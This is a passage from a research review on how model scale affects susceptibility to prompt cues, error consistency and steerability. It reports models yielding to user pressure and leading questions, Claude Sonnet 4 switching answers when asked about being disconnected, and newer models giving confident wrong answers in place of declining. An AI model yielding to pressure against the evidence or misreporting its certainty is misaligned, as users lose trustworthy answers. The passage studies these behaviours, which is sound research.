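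The training results also weaken the explanation based on perplexity. Training raised the ratio only from 1.45 to 1.51, well below the smallest model's 2.24, yet the trained model passed more often than the smallest one. If a shrinking ratio caused the failures, such a large improvement should have required a much larger rise in the ratio. The ratio may follow the pass rate across untrained models because both change with size.

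It's unclear how well the remedy works outside this test. The training documents came from the same generator as the test documents, so the model may have learned to recognize that generator's style of distraction. The test also has no cases where the user wants the model to act on notes in a document, such as a reviewer's requested changes. IFEval and IFBench check only whether the model still follows instructions in the request itself.

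### Examples that contradict what a model knows

An earlier experiment altered a cue that a model should usually follow, the labelled examples in its prompt. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", and then had models label a new text. A model could follow either the ordinary meaning of the words or the conflicting pattern in the examples.

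The researchers scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would score well, one that guessed would score about 50%, and one that learned the swap would score far below 50%. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each label, and they averaged the scores over six tasks with two labels each.

Small models' scores stayed fairly flat as the researchers swapped more of the labels, and often did not drop below chance even when every label was wrong. Some larger models followed the swapped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90% with correct labels to 23% with all of them swapped. The lowest score in Google's PaLM family, whose three sizes had the same training data and method, was 31%.

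This fits the idea that larger models draw more from consistent evidence. A single swapped label could be a mistake, but 32 very likely mean that the user wants the usual labels reversed. Larger models also did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning related to the task. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance with these labels, while the 540-billion-parameter model was well above it.

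Parameter count did not fully explain the results, though. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance accuracy when every label was wrong. Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models because it behaved like them, which makes the link between size and behavior look more consistent than it is.

Instruction tuning could also remove the ability to follow swapped labels. Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM learned "foo" and "bar" labels better than the base models did, but none fell below chance with swapped labels, even at 540 billion parameters. The tuning apparently strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meaning of words more than their ability to learn from examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a partial remedy. Training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels made instruction-tuned models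 of every size tested much better at following swapped labels, though the training included none.

Later results don't fully fit the account that small models ignore the examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched swapped labels about 52% of the time on one set of film reviews and 53% on another. Those rates are close to chance, so the examples disrupted the models' usual answers without teaching them the new rule, which gives a user little control.

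### Questions that suggest an answer

Leading questions had the opposite relation to size. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models from four families on problems in law, finance and medicine. In one problem, a person wants to sue a national chain over a branch that has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. The right legal category is courts, but a leading question can suggest consumer rights instead. The facts stay the same, so the suggestion should not change the answer.

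Kim and colleagues had models choose among four options in 500 cases, wording the question to suggest either the right option or a wrong one. The table shows accuracy when the question contained the suggestion but no argument for it. The difference between the two columns shows how much the suggestion affected the answers.

| Model | Right option suggested | Wrong option suggested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
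| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 34 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60 points |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19 points |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 36 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15 points |

The gap shrinks with every increase in model size. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 provide the best evidence, because the Phi models belong to different generations. High accuracy can't explain the pattern, since all nine models scored between 55% and 62% on a neutral version of the question, which left plenty of room for scores to rise or fall.

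The larger models also gained less from correct suggestions. When the question pointed to the correct option, Llama 3.1 8B got 84% right, against 67% for the 70B model. The smaller model was mostly agreeing with the user, so its higher score on these questions doesn't show that it is the better model. Agreeing also makes it less accurate when the user is wrong.

The trend was weaker for yes-or-no questions, on which average accuracy was only 52 to 61%. No model answered every version of any case correctly. That standard is strict, because each case produced more than 50 yes-or-no questions, but the failures show that even the 70B model's answers depended on the wording. Kim and colleagues also required immediate answers, so they didn't test how these models would do after written reasoning.

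The effect of a framing change can depend on whether it carries information. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote the background to a decision to emphasize different values while keeping the facts the same. For example, one version might describe a harmful post as unsafe for people, and another as a contested idea that opens a debate. This reversed 36% to 47% of decisions in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary paraphrases. Making an option more vivid reversed about as many decisions as paraphrasing it, or fewer.

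The same study offers tentative evidence that larger models are more sensitive, but the result needs to be replicated. Across three kinds of framing, the reported average reversal rate is 86% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29% for the 8-billion-parameter version. However, the table for the larger model has misprinted columns, and that model's reversal rate is almost as high for vividness, which had little effect on the smaller models. Hwang and colleagues used the larger model to test a remedy and drew no conclusion about size.

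### Errors planted in worked solutions

Larger models also resisted false information when they could check it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish the solutions. They altered the solutions in five ways, testing each alteration on 100 problems. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three models from one developer lost compared with finishing an unaltered solution.

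| Change to the partial solution | Ministral 3B | Ministral 8B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 58 | 29 | 8 |
| A change of units, such as minutes to seconds | 33 | 6 | 1 |
| Missing steps | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 6 | gained 3 | 1 |

Larger models had the greatest advantage when the partial solution contained a wrong calculation. In one problem, the partial solution added 42 and 14 buttons and got 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and gave the wrong answer without comment. When another solution subtracted 7 dollars from 40 and got 89, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the error, corrected it and reached the right total. Mistral Large also corrected that solution but didn't identify the faulty line.

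A model can detect these errors by redoing the calculation. A larger model is more likely to redo it correctly, and nothing then favors keeping the wrong number. On logic problems, however, Kawada and Kellis found that models often used answers they had just rejected, so a model that can detect an error may still fail to act on it.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a line relating robustness to model size for each type of change, using all 13 models. Robustness was the share of a model's original accuracy that remained after the change. For each tenfold increase in parameters, robustness rose by about 0.19 for wrong calculations, 0.07 for changed units, 0.03 for both missing steps and the author's supposed view, and 0.01 for irrelevant remarks. The exact slopes are doubtful because the sizes of the closed models are guesses, some as high as two trillion parameters. The comparison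 of Mistral's models doesn't depend on those guesses.

The results for changed units are also hard to interpret. A solution that continued in seconds could end with 9,600 seconds where the answer key had 160 minutes, and the scoring counted this as wrong although the two are equal. Some questions did not say which unit to use, so a model that kept the new unit may have followed the partial solution sensibly.

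The effects in the last two rows are small, so larger models had little room to improve. Irrelevant facts about a person's birth year or favourite number hardly affected most models of any size. These facts are closer to the harmless details that users worry about than the notes in DistractionIF, which contain instructions.

### Shopping contexts and user pressure

Two other experiments found no consistent effect of size. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Before the question, the researchers added a sentence about the shopper's situation. Some versions suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat after a small reward, and others suggested practicality, such as replacing something without overpaying. The prices and product descriptions stayed the same.

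Every model chose the expensive product more often after a cue about pleasure than after one about practicality, on average more than twice as often. The size of the effect varied with the cue. Presenting the purchase as a treat instead of an ordinary one raised the rate of expensive choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36%.

In the Qwen3 family, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were less sensitive to these cues than those with 4 and 8 billion. But in Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter model was about three times as sensitive as the one with 4 billion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen3 model tested. Written reasoning did not reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen3 models, and increased it in those with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

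Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training might explain the different trends, for instance if it rewards models for inferring what kind of person the user is. Such training could offset any steadiness gained from size. The sensitivity would then be partly desirable, because a user's wish for an upgrade is a good reason to recommend the better knife, though a gift card is a weaker one.

The cues had the most effect when a model chose almost evenly between the options without them. They had less effect on products already strongly associated with pleasure or practicality, such as watercolour paints or dish soap. A comparison of model sizes can therefore depend on which of each model's choices were close, as well as on how strongly the model responds to a cue. Gemma 27B might look more sensitive than Gemma 4B partly because more of its choices were nearly even. The published comparison of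 choice rates does not rule this out.

Pressure from users produced an even less regular pattern. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) asked nineteen models to rate scientific confidence in 770 claims as very high, high, medium or low. The claims came from two official assessments of climate change in the United States. In some prompts, the user argued for the rating farthest from the correct one.

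The table shows accuracy when the user said that researchers disagreed with the right rating and the prompt included no evidence for the claim.

| Family | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M: 54.2%; 1B: 0%; 4B: 0% | 12B: 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0%; 7B: 7.4% | 32B: 36% |

The smallest Gemma had the steadiest score in the table, 54.2% with or without the pressure, but it may have answered "high" almost every time, which was correct for 53.9% of the claims. If so, the pressure made no difference only because nothing in the prompt affected the model's answer. The 1- and 4-billion-parameter models did respond to the pressure and got every claim wrong. The 12-billion-parameter model got some right.

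The effect also depended on the type of pressure. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell only from 32% to 28% when the user cited researchers, but to 15% when the user questioned whether the right rating was too high or too low. For Mistral 7B, citing researchers cut accuracy from 53% to 4%. A user therefore could not rely on a ranking of models under one kind of pressure to predict how the models would respond to another.

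Adding evidence did not always help. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy under the same appeal to researchers fell from 27% to 17% when the prompt included a summary of the evidence, and to 12% when it also described gaps in the research. The passage about uncertainty may have made the user's objection seem more plausible. Its accuracy rose to 47% when Koneru and colleagues added the report's own explanation of its confidence, which often uses the same terms as the answer options. Even with that explanation, Qwen2.5 32B was right only 67% of the time.

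Each sample user message ends by asking the model to rate the claim "accordingly", so a model that gives the user's rating is also following an instruction, and the failures here are not all simple flattery. An instruction-tuned model has to interpret this as a request for either an independent judgement or a rating that matches the objection, and the test counts only the independent judgement as correct.

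### Recognizing a cue and judging it

The cues that lost influence in larger models were mostly ones that a model could check, such as a wrong sum or a misleading question that conflicted with the facts of the case. Larger models are better at working out the sum or applying the facts, so the correct answer competes more strongly with the false cue.

Consistent examples gained influence, at least in base models, because they were the best available evidence of what the user wanted. Stray notes also gained influence in Qwen3. A model can't reject a stray request for a numbered list by checking facts, because a request isn't true or false. It has to work out that the request was meant for someone else, and the user's instruction may be its only guide. Shopping cues and objections from users fall between these cases because they can be both informative and misleading. Their influence increased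 in some model families and decreased in others.

One possible explanation is that a model must first recognize what a cue suggests and then judge whether to act on it, and that these two abilities may improve at different sizes. Very small models might miss the suggestion, somewhat larger ones might follow it uncritically, and still larger ones might weigh it against the rest of the prompt. Gemma's results under pressure fit this sequence. The results with planted calculations don't show the first stage, perhaps because even a 3-billion-parameter model can carry a wrong number into the next step.

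If this is right, the decline on DistractionIF could reverse in larger models with similar training. The better scores of proprietary models are consistent with that, but they could equally come from the kind of training that improved the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to ask models of widely varying sizes whether a note is a request and whom it is for, and then test whether the models obey it anyway.

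When a detail in a prompt looks like a legitimate request, a larger model's better understanding can make a mistake more likely, unless its training has also taught it whose requests to follow. The evidence so far supports this concern, but not the broader claim that larger models react more to every meaningful detail.

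## How consistent a model's errors are and whether people can foresee them

The experiments so far changed the prompt and recorded the effect on the model's output. A model can also be unpredictable when the prompt stays the same, because its answers may vary by chance. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can surprise people by failing on questions they expected it to get right. A model could therefore become less sensitive to rewording and still be hard to predict.

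### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher, argued in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. The evidence came from 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations, five ranked these by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Entries that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. These rankings are only opinions. The question about coherence also combined whether something pursues a single goal with whether it undermines itself, though a large company might pursue dozens of goals without undermining any of them.

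Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran each question at least 30 times and compared the answers with the correct one. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance measures how far the individual answers scatter around that average. Then:

error = bias² + variance

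error incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

Error incoherence is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong option every time, and 1 for a model whose average answer is correct and whose mistakes all come from variation around that average. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of the formula based on log probabilities, but a version based on squared distances gave similar patterns.

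The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's attitude to its own safety. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every run. The researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

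### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on every kind of task. The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average or, for programming problems, by how many actions it took. In Qwen3's answers to GPQA, the rise was nearly the same at every model size, even though the larger models got more questions right.

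Question difficulty might explain why incoherence rises with reasoning length, since models reason for longer on harder questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

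The effect of model size on incoherence varied between experiments. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors on every group. Their errors were also less incoherent on the easy questions. On the hardest group, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than model size did.

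Size had a clearer effect when the researchers trained their own small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used an ordinary program to step down to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function from 20,000 random starting positions. They wrote each position and step as a string of digits and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step. Finally, they had each model generate its own steps from 4,096 new starting positions. Larger models ended nearer the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so their incoherence rose.

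These small transformers always chose the most probable token, so their variance comes from different starting positions rather than random sampling. The smaller ones also stopped making progress after a certain number of steps, when they could no longer follow the right path. This kept their variance down and explains part of the trend.

### A larger share of a smaller error

An invented example shows why a rise in incoherence need not make a model less predictable.

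| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Error incoherence | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The large model's incoherence is more than twice as high, but only because bias fell faster than variance. Its answers scatter less than half as much and lie much closer to the truth, so people can guess its next answer more easily.

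Each programming problem comes with several automatic tests, which a program either passes or fails. Suppose a model's program passes a given test in 27 of 30 runs. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so incoherence is 0.9. If it passes in only 3 of 30 runs, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is still 0.09, so incoherence is 0.1. For any single test, incoherence equals the pass rate. The two cases are equally easy to predict, because someone who bets on the usual result will be right nine times out of ten in both.

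That arithmetic doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning. When the model had taken more actions, its programs failed more of the tests, but a larger share of those failures were on tests the same model passed in other runs.

High incoherence makes failures harder to diagnose. The small model's mistakes mostly recur on every run, so a developer can study them and warn users about them, whereas many of the large model's mistakes disappear on the second attempt. However, the large model's mistakes are easier to remove. Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged, which Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 answers. Averaging four answers would halve the large model's error in the table, from 0.06 to 0.03, but reduce the small model's by less than a fifth, from 0.40 to about 0.33. Averaging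 is of little use once an agent has acted on a mistaken answer, for example by deleting a file.

### Two critiques and a reply

RobertM's LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected first to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour. By the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. RobertM concluded that a high incoherence score is no reason to expect that a very capable system won't pursue harmful goals, though the paper and an accompanying blog post had leaned towards that inference. The small transformers failed for lack of ability, so their bias is not evidence that they had the wrong goal.

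According to the same post, the paper was selective in what it emphasized about size. In one of the Gemma 3 comparisons, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the fifth. One commenter added that variation isn't always a fault. A good poker player has to vary their play, and a writer who asks for ten story ideas doesn't want the same idea ten times.

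One of the paper's researchers replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The current version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence" throughout. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

A second critique was that the pattern could come from the difficulty of the questions, in which case it would not show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. Splitting the answers to one question by length does hold the question fixed, but some questions may allow only one answer after a short argument and several plausible answers after a long one. Anybody who reasoned at length about such a question would then give more varied answers. This is a fair objection to the causal claim, but a user who sees an unusually long chain of reasoning still has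 grounds to ask again.

Sohl-Dickstein replied to the first critique that the blog post had been hasty and its wording needed correcting, but that the paper was sound. He said that AI companies work to reduce the total number of errors, while the paper examines what the remaining errors look like. He argued that a model with tiny bias and larger variance would be preferable to the reverse, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from one run to the next. On model size, he pointed out that incoherence rose clearly with intelligence in two of the three settings, and concluded that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

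The rise was clear in the survey of opinions and the small transformers. Results were mixed in the third setting, the only one that used real language models of different sizes. The reply therefore gives much stronger support for the modest claim that scale alone doesn't remove inconsistent errors than for the claim that larger language models are generally more erratic.

The study also provides little evidence about prompts. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers generally ran each question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before it, so the variance combines chance with the influence of the examples. This applies to all the comparisons of Qwen3 sizes. Only the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 runs on GPQA left the examples out, and in those runs larger models also tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions. The researchers did not reword questions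 or plant cues in any of these tests.

### Other tests that repeat a prompt

Two other studies offer some support for the idea that larger models' outputs vary more from run to run. One of them, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), measured several aspects of AI agents' reliability. Larger models were generally more robust, safer and better at judging their own chances of success, but often less consistent from run to run. Reliability also improved more slowly than accuracy. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, reliability had barely improved even in the latest models.

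Whether a drop in consistency matters depends on what varies. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) had models write a clinical note several times from the same prompt. The Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the smallest of its line, produced exactly the same text every time. In the Anthropic, Meta and Mistral families, the smaller models were more repeatable than the larger ones. But the meaning of the notes stayed more than 96% consistent in every model, including some that never wrote the same text twice. The larger models' notes were also more correct in every family except Mistral, and a doctor would probably value correctness over identical wording.

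### Errors on easy questions in models from 2020 to 2023

A model's errors are easier to manage if they occur where people expect them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared model errors with human expectations. The newest models in the study, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, date from 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but it covers a wide range of model sizes.

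The researchers tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT line, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project with models from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Some were base models and others were instruction-tuned. The LLaMA and BLOOM models included nine pairs of a base model and its tuned version, which helped to separate the effects of size and tuning.

The five tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, for instance by reordering a schedule. The team surveyed people about how hard the questions looked and converted their replies into the expected failure rate of an average person, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, "ngiotuq" 50 and a 16-letter anagram 97. Every model answered each question in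 15 natural wordings, giving about 4.2 million answers in total.

Human judgement of difficulty was a useful guide on average, since accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose for nearly every model and task. But even the best models had almost no range of easy questions on which they could be trusted completely. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest level of any task, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It was reliable only on science questions up to medium difficulty, which it answered almost perfectly.

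Zhou and colleagues also counted answers that avoid the question, whether by declining or by producing something that isn't an answer. Avoidance shrank sharply in the tuned models and had almost vanished in GPT-4, and wrong answers took up much of the space. To track this, they used the share of wrong answers among all those that were not correct:

wrong ÷ (wrong + avoided)

In a hypothetical example, an early model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, so wrong answers make up 38% of its failures. A later model gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong, which raises that share to 88%. The later model is far more useful, and when it answers it is right 63% of the time instead of 40%, but its failures are harder to notice because most of them look like ordinary answers. In the real models, tuning accounts for much of the rise in this share, though the share also rose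 with training compute among the base models. Much of the early models' avoidance was text that made no sense as an answer, so describing the change as a loss of caution would overstate how cautious they were.

In a second survey, participants judged whether a model's answers were right and often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they could see were hard. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check, were the only questions on which both the model and the participants rarely erred. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

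### What the same study found about wording

In spite of its title, the article found that stability under rewording improved with both size and tuning. The measure asks how likely a result is to survive a change of wording:

stability = ½ × [P(correct in another wording | correct in one) + P(not correct in another wording | not correct in one)]

The researchers rescale this to run from 0 to 100. At 0, the result under one wording doesn't help predict the result under the next. When both are computed over the same answers, the rescaled score equals 100% minus Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score. Models C and D, the invented examples used to explain brittleness, would score 76 and 47, respectively, even though D is more accurate. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't automatically raise stability, and the ceiling effect alone can't explain the improvement that Zhou and colleagues found.

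The base GPT-3 and LLaMA models were highly sensitive to wording, even for simple addition. Tuned models were less sensitive but still had what the article calls pockets of variability at every level of difficulty. Some wordings that worked well on hard questions caused more errors on easy ones, so a user who chooses a prompt by testing it on hard questions could unknowingly get worse answers to easy ones.

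This design tests the effect of wording more directly than the bias and variance study does. All the models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from the choice of tokens, so differences between wordings are unlikely to be due to chance. For the same reason, the results can't show how much a model's answers vary when a user repeats a prompt at ordinary settings. Survey participants judged questions and answers but weren't asked to predict which wording would fail.

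### Later checks on newer models

Zhou and colleagues soon collected examples from four models released too late for their article. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview unscrambled the 19 letters of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The o1 models sometimes reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 behaved similarly.

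These are hand-picked examples, so they show that the problems persisted but not how often they occurred. The examples of prompt sensitivity are even weaker evidence. Each pairs a wording that got a right answer with one that got a wrong answer, but every model except Llama ran in its ordinary chat interface, where asking twice in the same words might also have produced one right answer and one wrong one.

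Outside experts questioned how widely the findings apply. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya, a computational linguist in Madrid, reported that when he tried the article's example prompts on o1-preview, it did significantly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, noted that anagrams and long additions are unusually hard for language models and that few people use them for these tasks. Haya's trial was as informal as the team's own examples, and their results are compatible because a model can solve most of the old problems and still misread "myyum".

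*How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025), a later work by one of the article's researchers, describes a way to bring back useful avoidance. A system estimates a model's confidence in each answer and replaces any answer below a threshold, such as 80%, with "I don't know". The aim is for users to get either a correct answer or "I don't know" within a region of easy questions. That would make failures easier to anticipate without making the model any larger or more accurate.

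### What people expect a model to get right

Users usually guess what a model can do from seeing it succeed or fail at something else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in mathematics, law, literature and other subjects.

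A more capable model can produce worse results if people draw the wrong conclusions from what they see it do. The paper describes two hypothetical models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user correctly recognizes the first model's limits and asks it ten arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The user sees that the second model can do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks it ten questions of each of the three kinds. It fails the single-variable calculus questions, a third of the total.

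Vafa and colleagues combined the survey data with models' actual answers to see whether this happens with real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when the consequences were serious, because a short exchange left people overconfident about the largest models. These stakes were set in the analysis, and participants did not see real money or real patients at risk. The models also dated from early 2024 or before, when few people had long experience with them.

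People may make these mistaken guesses partly because they treat a model like a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants projected human ideas of difficulty onto a language model, although these did not apply to it. But in *SciPredict* (2026), which had models predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, models made more errors on questions that people rated as harder. These human ratings predicted the errors better than the models' own ratings of difficulty and confidence did.

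How predictable a model seems also depends on the information used to forecast its results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) trained programs to forecast which questions a model would get right, then tried them on tests left out of the training. One program used ratings of what each question demands, such as particular kinds of knowledge or reasoning, and another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the question's text. The last two columns of the table show how often each program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5.

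| Model | Accuracy | Forecast from demands | Forecast from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 46% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65% | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The first program's forecasts improve steadily as Llama models get larger. The second program's forecasts get worse, and for the three largest non-reasoning models in the table they were worse than guessing. The drop between GPT-4o and o1-mini suggests that the demand ratings capture reasoning models' failures less well. Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the two models' scores are close. The forecasters are programs, so the figures show how much regularity exists, not how much of it a person would notice.

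People can learn some of that regularity. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped the questions in two datasets by topic and other labels, and found sizeable groups on which a model often failed. Teaching users these patterns helped them anticipate the model's errors, but did not similarly improve the accuracy of users and model working together. This teaching also depends on finding the patterns first, and the automated methods for doing so still need to improve.

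## Experiments that steer models of different sizes

Someone who can't predict a model's answer may still get the result they want by writing a clearer prompt or trying again. Steering experiments measure how well this works. A researcher chooses a target, such as a more formal text or a less agreeable character, tries to move the model towards it and records the result. If scale makes models harder to control, larger models should miss the target by more or make more unrequested changes. Janus's impression that base GPT-4 often stuck to its own interpretation of a text suggests that larger models may be harder to control.

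Most of these experiments steer models with prompts, as ordinary users do. Others use activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs.

### Distance, overshoot and side effects

The simplest way to score steering is to prompt a model in two opposite directions and measure how far apart the results are. A wide gap shows that the prompt has a strong effect, but not that a user can get results in between or that the rest of the output stayed the same.

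Chang and colleagues score both problems by turning the two parts of their steering error, the distance between the requested text and the one the model wrote, into ratios:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ distance requested

side effects = error at right angles to that direction ÷ distance the text actually moved

In a hypothetical example, reading difficulty and length each run from 0 to 1. A user wants to make a text 0.4 harder to read without changing its length.

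| Rewrite | Change in difficulty | Change in length | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly harder and much longer | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Too hard, same length | +0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact copy of the original | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0 |

The miscalibration score ignores the direction of the error, so the first two rewrites score the same even though one falls short of the target and the other overshoots it. The copy has no side effects because it changes nothing, so a low side-effect score means little unless the text also moved towards the target.

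### Steering a persona

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a prompt can change a model's apparent character. The IBM researchers used 32 traits, including agreeableness, political views and a belief that the end justifies the means. They gave each model one or more principles to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." Then they asked whether it would say other statements about the same trait, and counted the yes and no answers.

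Their index compares the model's answers with those of an imaginary model that always answers in line with the target:

steerability = (distance from the target before steering − distance after steering) ÷ distance between the two extremes

Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 70% of the time. If a prompt raises this to 80%, the index is about 0.1. If the opposite prompt lowers it to 20%, the index in that direction is about 0.5. Even perfect steering towards agreeableness could score only 0.3, because the model started at 70%. A low score can therefore mean that a model is hard to steer or that it started near the limit.

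The table gives the average scores for traits of personality and preference after a single principle.

| Model | Towards the trait | Away from the trait |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| IBM Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Microsoft Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Microsoft Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Meta Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Steering had a limited effect, and it moved every model further away from these traits than towards them, perhaps partly because many of the starting points were far from neutral.

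In both pairs of models that differ in size, the larger model moved further in each direction. Miehling and colleagues conclude that larger models are more steerable, but two pairs are weak evidence for that. The two Granite models come from different releases, and across all kinds of traits they moved away from the target trait by almost the same amount (0.16 and 0.15). Both eight-billion-parameter Llama models also moved further away from the personality traits than the larger Phi-3 medium did.

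More advanced models also tended to need fewer principles before their answers stopped changing. Miehling and colleagues suggest that such models can infer what the user wants from less text and then treat further principles as redundant. This is close to what the argument about better interpretation predicts, and here better interpretation helps the user. But extra principles sometimes weakened the steering effect, especially in Phi-3 medium.

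### Rewriting a text without changing the rest

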